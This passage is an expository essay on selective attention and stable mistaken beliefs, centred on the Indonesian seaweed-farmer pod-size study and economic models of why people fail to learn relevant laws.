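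People may also misjudge how much effort attention takes. *Is Attention Produced Optimally?* (Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues, 2023) measured how much people would pay to make a task less demanding. They offered more when accuracy earned them more, but the increase was smaller than it would have been if they had judged that effort correctly. Experience and feedback did not necessarily remove the error.

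These tasks concern attention to states. Participants in the maze experiments knew that obstacles would block their way, and participants in the ball experiments knew how the colours determined their payoffs. People who know the laws of a task can work out which states are worth checking. Without that knowledge, they must guess which features are worth watching, and a wrong guess can be hard to discover.

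### Seaweed farmers and the size of their pods

Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014), in *Learning Through Noticing*, studied farmers in the Nusa Penida district of Indonesia, where people have grown seaweed since the early 1980s. The farmers drive stakes into the shallow sea floor and stretch lines between them. They cut seaweed from the last harvest into pieces, called pods, and tie these to the lines. A crop takes 35 to 40 days to grow. The average farmer had about 18 years of experience, enough for well over a hundred harvests.

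The researchers first surveyed 489 farmers about their methods. Nearly all could say how far apart their lines were and had an opinion about the best distance between pods. But 86% couldn't say how large their pods were, and 87% wouldn't guess the best size. The pods weighed about 106 grams on average, and their weight varied widely even within a single farmer's plot.

Hanna and colleagues then ran trials on the plots of 117 randomly chosen farmers. In one version, 65 farmers cut their pods as usual, and the researchers sorted these into small, medium and large before planting them on separate lines. In the other, 52 farmers planted pods from a wider range of sizes, spaced either 15 or 20 centimetres apart. With about 300 pods per farmer, the researchers could estimate which size grew best on each plot.

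| Change in pod size | Median predicted gain in income |
|---|---|
| From the farmer's average size to the best size already in use | 7% |
| From the worst size already in use to the best | 23% |
| From the farmer's average size to the best in the wider range | 38% |

These figures are predictions from the trial harvests, not measured incomes. They assume that prices would stay the same, although prices might fall if every farmer produced more. The first two rows compare sizes that the farmers were already planting, so every season they had data on their own lines that could have shown them the best size. They had little to gain by changing the distance between pods, because for 80% of those who tested it, the best distance was the usual 15 centimetres.

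### Raw results and a summary

The farmers watched or helped as the researchers planted, weighed and recorded the pods, so they had access to all the raw results. When the researchers returned after the trials, they found no significant change in pod size compared with a control group. They then gave each farmer a simple table that showed the returns from each size and marked the best one. About two months later, the farmers' pod size had risen by about 7 grams and the share who reported changing a technique had risen by about 16 percentage points, both relative to the control group.

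The 7-gram increase is only weakly significant, and it was not significant in an analysis that allowed for fixed differences between farmers. There is stronger evidence that the farmers responded more to the summary than to the raw trial (*p* = 0.003). The average may understate how much they changed, since according to the table some farmers should plant larger pods and others smaller ones. But most of the measured change came from the farmers who had sorted their usual pods. Those who had tried the wider range had more to gain, yet the average size of the pods they planted rose by only about 2 grams, an estimate too imprecise to tell whether they responded at all.

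Hanna and colleagues consider several other explanations. The farmers could probably feel the difference between their pods, since sizes on a typical plot varied by about 39 grams and people can detect a 2% change in weight. Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to be the problem either, because the same farmers had found a good distance between pods. They also don't seem to have believed their pod sizes were already the best, because they changed them after reading the summary.

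The design leaves some doubt about why the summary worked. Every farmer in the trials knew that a summary was coming, which gave them less reason to study the raw results. The table also identified the best size, so some may have followed advice without noticing any pattern. But only about 10% of farmers had said they would change their methods on the advice of a government or charity, compared with about 40% who said they would because of results from other plots. The best evidence that inattention was the problem is that farmers did poorly on the feature they couldn't describe and well on one they could.

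### How a belief about relevance protects itself

To explain the farmers' mistake, Hanna and colleagues adapted a model of selective attention that Joshua Schwartzstein published in 2014. In their version, a farmer starts with a belief about how likely each feature of his method is to affect the harvest. Attending to a feature takes effort, so he attends only to those that seem likely enough to matter. If he ignores a feature, its value varies at random, and he sees the harvest but doesn't remember the value that went with it.

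Suppose the fruit grower thinks there is a probability of 0.05 that bird calls predict insects, when in fact they do. She could find out by writing down the calls and the insects for one season, at a cost of 3. Knowing the law would then be worth 3 to her in each of the next ten seasons, or 30 in all. Keeping the record is worthwhile only if the probability she assigns to the law exceeds

$$\frac{\text{cost of attention}}{\text{value of the law if it holds}}=\frac{3}{30}=0.1$$

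Her probability is below this threshold, so she doesn't keep the record. During the season, she sees insects on about half the days. She would see this whether or not the calls predicted insects, so by Bayes' rule her probability stays at 0.05. A year later, she has only nine seasons left to use the law. The threshold has risen to 3/27, or about 0.11, so she has even less reason to start. Over the whole period, she loses 30 − 3 = 27.

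A neighbour who had kept such a record could help her by summarising it. If reading the summary costs her only 0.1, the threshold falls to 0.1/30, or about 0.003, and even her doubtful 5% is well above it. The summary would help even if she could have observed everything in it herself. More days of birdsong would not help, because she would ignore those too.

Hanna and colleagues prove that losses of this kind have no upper limit. If the insect law were worth 3,000 instead of 30, the threshold would be 0.001, but a gardener who assigned the law a probability of 0.0005 would still ignore it and lose 2,997. In standard models of rational inattention, such as Gabaix's, people know what is worth attending to, so their losses are limited. A gardener who knew that the insect law was true would ignore it only if it was worth less than the 3 she would give up to attend to it, so she could never lose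 more than that.

This differs from the problem of the optimistic agent that never tries an option and so lacks the data to learn which laws govern it. The seaweed farmers had such data, since they unintentionally tried a range of pod sizes every season. It also differs from never having thought of a law, because an agent can consider a law and still never test it. Doctors, for example, dismissed hand-washing long after others had suggested that it might prevent deaths in childbirth.

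### Where beliefs about relevance come from

Hanna and colleagues suggest that the farmers ignored pod size because they knew from other crops that the distance between seeds usually affects a harvest, while the size of a seed often does not. They also describe farmers in northern India who replaced their bullocks with tractors. Bullocks need protection from the cold, and in cold weather these farmers put blankets over the tractors' hoods, which can make an engine overheat. They also neglected to clean the air filters, which bullocks don't have.

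Memory may also matter. At harvest, a farmer can still see how far apart the pods are, but he would have to remember their original size from more than a month earlier. So even farmers who thought size and distance were equally likely to matter might have learned only about distance.

The more features a task has, the more likely it is that someone will overlook an important one. Suppose each of *N* features matters with probability *p*, and the agent correctly expects an important feature to matter with probability *q*. The chance of overlooking at least one important feature is then

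$$1-\big(pq+1-p\big)^N$$

If *p* is 0.3 and *q* is 0.8, this probability is 6% for one feature, 46% for ten and 92% for forty. So even a person who judges each feature well is very likely to miss something in a task with many features.

Hanna and colleagues point to similar patterns elsewhere. In one experiment, consultants advised Indian textile plants to record defects and clear rubbish from the factory floor, among other things, and productivity rose by 17%. In another, the death rate within 30 days of surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after eight hospitals introduced a checklist. These cases fit the theory but have other explanations, since consultants can bring new knowledge and checklists help people who forget a step. Hanna and colleagues suggest asking managers beforehand how often their floors are cleaned. If the theory is right, advice should help most where managers answer "I don't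 know".

### Which errors last

In *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*, Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2023) ask which mistaken beliefs get corrected and which survive when people notice only what they consider useful. In their theory, a person begins with a model of the world that may be wrong, and abandons it if what she notices is far more likely under a compelling alternative. An error is stable if she can keep attending to everything that is useful according to her model without noticing anything that would make her abandon it.

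They give the example of someone who often takes a cold medicine that has no effect. Suppose half of all colds clear up within three days. She is sure that only 10% of untreated colds clear up that fast, but she isn't sure how well the medicine works. She therefore keeps track of the colds she treats, finds that half of them clear up quickly, and concludes that the medicine makes quick recovery five times as likely. She doesn't keep track of untreated colds because she thinks she already knows about them. If she had been unsure about both, she would have recorded both and discovered her mistake.

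Misplaced confidence can therefore do more harm than ignorance. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues give this as one reason "fresh eyes" are valuable. A newcomer to the garden who thinks bird calls have an even chance of predicting insects will keep a record, while an experienced gardener who puts the chance at 5% will not.

People who ignore something relevant tend to stay wrong longer than people who track something irrelevant. A gardener who wrongly believes that the phase of the moon affects her beans has a reason to record it, and she can learn from the record that it makes no difference. If she wrongly ignores bird calls, she has no such record to correct her. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to keep using categories that are too broad than categories that are too fine. But people don't always discover that a law is false. The patient keeps believing in her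 medicine because the evidence against it comes from the colds she ignores.

The task also affects which errors people notice, and these aren't necessarily the errors that cause the largest losses. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues discuss a bagel seller who tracks his profits. If he misjudges how many bagels people will buy at his usual price, his profits will differ from what he expected. If he misjudges how many they would buy at another price, his profits may look just as he expected, so he may not notice the mistake even if it costs him more.

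Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues' theory explains the farmers slightly differently from Hanna and colleagues' model. In the model, the fruit grower ignores a law that she thinks is possible, because testing it doesn't seem worthwhile. In the theory, people attend to anything they think could eventually be useful, so an error lasts only if they rule out the truth completely. The fruit grower would then test the insect law if she gave it a 5% chance of being true, but not if she gave it no chance. The survey of seaweed farmers can't show which description fits them better, because it covered what they knew about pod size but not how likely they thought it was to matter.

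### Actual and believed relevance

The law relating pod size to harvests was relevant to the seaweed farmers, since knowing it would have raised their incomes. They hadn't learned it because they didn't expect it to be relevant. So to predict which laws an agent will learn, we have to know what it believes about them, as well as its goal and limits. This is consistent with the theorem that agents able to achieve a wide range of goals must know how their environment works, because the theorem applies to agents that do nearly as well as possible, and by Hanna and colleagues' estimates the farmers did not.

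A second goal can sometimes correct a mistaken belief. If the fruit grower takes up birdwatching, she will write down the calls for her own pleasure, and may then notice that insects follow some of them. The new goal can help even if this law is useless for birdwatching, as long as it leads her to record a feature that the old goal led her to ignore.

Mistaken beliefs also make it harder to interpret agreement between agents. Most of the seaweed farmers ignored pod size, and about half of those surveyed had learned the work from their parents. An observer who assumed that experienced people learn whatever is useful would have concluded that pod size didn't matter. When agents with different goals all ignore the same law, the law may be useless to them, or they may share a belief that none of them has tested.
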